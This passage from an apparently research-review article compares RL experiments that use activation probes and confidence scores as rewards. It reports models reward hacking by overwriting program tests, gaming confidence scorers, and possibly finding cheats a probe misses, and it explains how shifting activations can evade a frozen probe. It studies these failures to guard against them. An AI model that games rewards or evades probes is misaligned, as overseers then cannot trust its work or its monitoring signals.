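With α = 2, the main setting, the penalty can make the reward negative. The multiplier is about 0 for a response just above the average and −0.46 for one a standard deviation above it, which turns the full reward of 3.5 into −1.6. With α = 1, that same response would still get a reward of 0.94. This may be why the method did little at lower strengths. Phi-4-mini still cheated 84% of the time at α = 1, compared with 24.9% at α = 2. Llama cheated 15.1% of the time at α = 2.

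Honest performance also recovered. Without access to the tests, the penalised Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of new problems, compared with 1.2% for the unpenalised model that cheated and 15.2% for a model trained without the loophole. Subtracting a penalty from the reward worked less well than multiplying, leaving cheating rates at 64.8% and 47.8%.

If training shifted all the activations equally, every score would change by the same amount, and z would stay the same because responses are compared within a group. This comparison therefore rules out the simplest way of evading a probe, which defeated the frozen harmfulness probe in the previous section.

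The paper states that the method reads the score from the last token of the prompt, but every response to a prompt shares that token's activations, so z would always be zero. The score presumably comes from the response instead, and the reading model appears to be the policy.

Wu and Tang justify keeping their shortcut direction fixed by showing that it is stable under ordinary reinforcement learning. With or without the loophole, a direction recomputed after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. They don't report the similarity after training with the penalty, when training optimized against the direction. They also don't report the shortcut scores of the cheating that remained. Low scores would mean that the policy had begun to find cheats that the readout misses.

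### Rewarding confidence

Several groups have rewarded models for being confident, hoping that confidence tracks correctness. Confidence isn't a concept readout, but these experiments are relevant because they vary the reading model and show what can happen after early gains.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, measured how far the model's prediction for each next token was from giving every token the same probability, and used the average over a response as the only reward. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a competition maths test from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% it reached with rewards for correct answers. On a programming test, the model scored 15.3% with this reward and 8.5% with rewards for correct answers.

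Zhao and colleagues also compared scoring responses with a fixed model and scoring them with the policy itself as it changed. With the fixed model, the policy began raising its score around step 100 by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Responses grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the policy scored its own responses. In another comparison, they put confidence directly into the loss, with gradients passing through it, and performance collapsed, whereas using it as a reward worked.

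A reader that changes with the policy can still give higher scores as accuracy falls. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, ran the same method on Qwen3-1.7B. Between steps 30 and 80, average confidence rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy on held-out maths problems fell from 73% to zero. A Llama model's accuracy also fell to zero. In one late response, the Qwen model repeatedly checked its list of divisors, with growing confidence, but still left out a number it had worked out earlier.

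Lu and colleagues slowed the decline by making the reward harder to earn. They sort the tokens of each response by confidence and compare responses in ten windows, from the most confident tokens to the least. A response has to win at least eight windows to beat another, and it earns a reward only if it beats three quarters of its rivals. Accuracy during training then fell from 75% mid-run to 71% at the end, whereas with the original method it fell from 69% to 25%. Simpler changes helped much less. Rewarding only the two most confident responses to each problem raised peak accuracy, but accuracy still ended at 6%.

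Other work suggests that this pattern is general. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that several confidence-based rewards improve performance at first and then reduce it, and that models that were already instruction-tuned tend to get worse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that every method of this kind eventually fails, whatever the settings. Such rewards amplify what the model already prefers, which helps as long as those preferences are mostly right. Lu and colleagues' variant was published later and may be an exception, or it may just take longer to fail.

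### Comparing the cases

| Experiment | Reading model | Readout | Other parts of the reward | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Fixed | Probes fitted to about 628,000 graded replies | Legibility, specificity, a balance of actions, KL penalty | 360 | Fewer false claims |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy, probe alone | Reloaded each round | Linear probe, AUROC 0.98 | Very weak KL penalty | 100 | Accuracy fell by about 45% in both runs |
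| Yeung and Ramaswamy, probe × checker | Not specified | Probe for correctness | Exact check of the answer | 100 | No collapse |
| Wu and Tang | Apparently the policy | Direction from 60 sentence pairs | Program tests, which the model could overwrite | 100 or more | Much less cheating |
| Zhao and colleagues, fixed scorer | Fixed | Confidence | KL penalty | About 100 | Accuracy collapsed |
| Lu and colleagues, original method | The policy | Confidence | KL penalty | 80 | Accuracy fell to zero |

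A fixed reading model isn't enough to explain Goodfire's success, because Zhao and colleagues' scorer was also fixed and failed, as did a fixed lie detector in some of Cundy and Gleave's runs.

AUROC does not distinguish the cases either, since the arithmetic probe's was 0.98. Readout quality in a broader sense may still matter. In an earlier version of their method, Prasad and colleagues had the original model grade replies in writing instead of reading its activations, and the policy trained on those grades hallucinated more. This comes close to changing only the readout. The probes in the final version were also trained on a much wider range of text than Countdown offers, so a single writing style may have been less reliable at earning a high score.

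Another possible explanation is that Goodfire's policy had to satisfy a judge as well as the probes, while the arithmetic policy had to satisfy only the probe. But the judge checked how a reply was written, not whether it was true, so a response full of tidy, numbered steps would probably have passed.

Run length alone can't explain why Yeung and Ramaswamy's arithmetic runs failed and Goodfire's hallucination run didn't, since the arithmetic runs failed within 100 steps and the hallucination run had 360 much larger ones. But Yeung and Ramaswamy used a learning rate ten times as high on a model with a twenty-fourth of the parameters, so their policy may have changed more in less time. If so, Goodfire's run could have stopped before reaching the equivalent of step 30 in the arithmetic runs.

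The explanation with the most support from elsewhere is that the two policies differed in how easily they could earn the reward honestly. A model can always withdraw a doubtful claim, but a model with half a billion parameters can't solve a puzzle beyond its ability, though it can easily write tidy reasoning whether or not it solves the puzzle. Wu and Tang found the same pattern with ordinary rewards. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly and never returned to cheating on them, while the weaker Llama model did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. The collapse of confidence rewards beyond what a model knows also fits this explanation.

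We can't tell which explanations are right for the two main cases, because the experiments differ in all these respects at once. It would help to repeat the arithmetic training with a reading model that never changes, and to repeat the hallucination training without the judge or the balancing rule. The arithmetic run would be cheap, since Yeung and Ramaswamy spent about $185 in total on their two probe-reward runs and the tests that followed.
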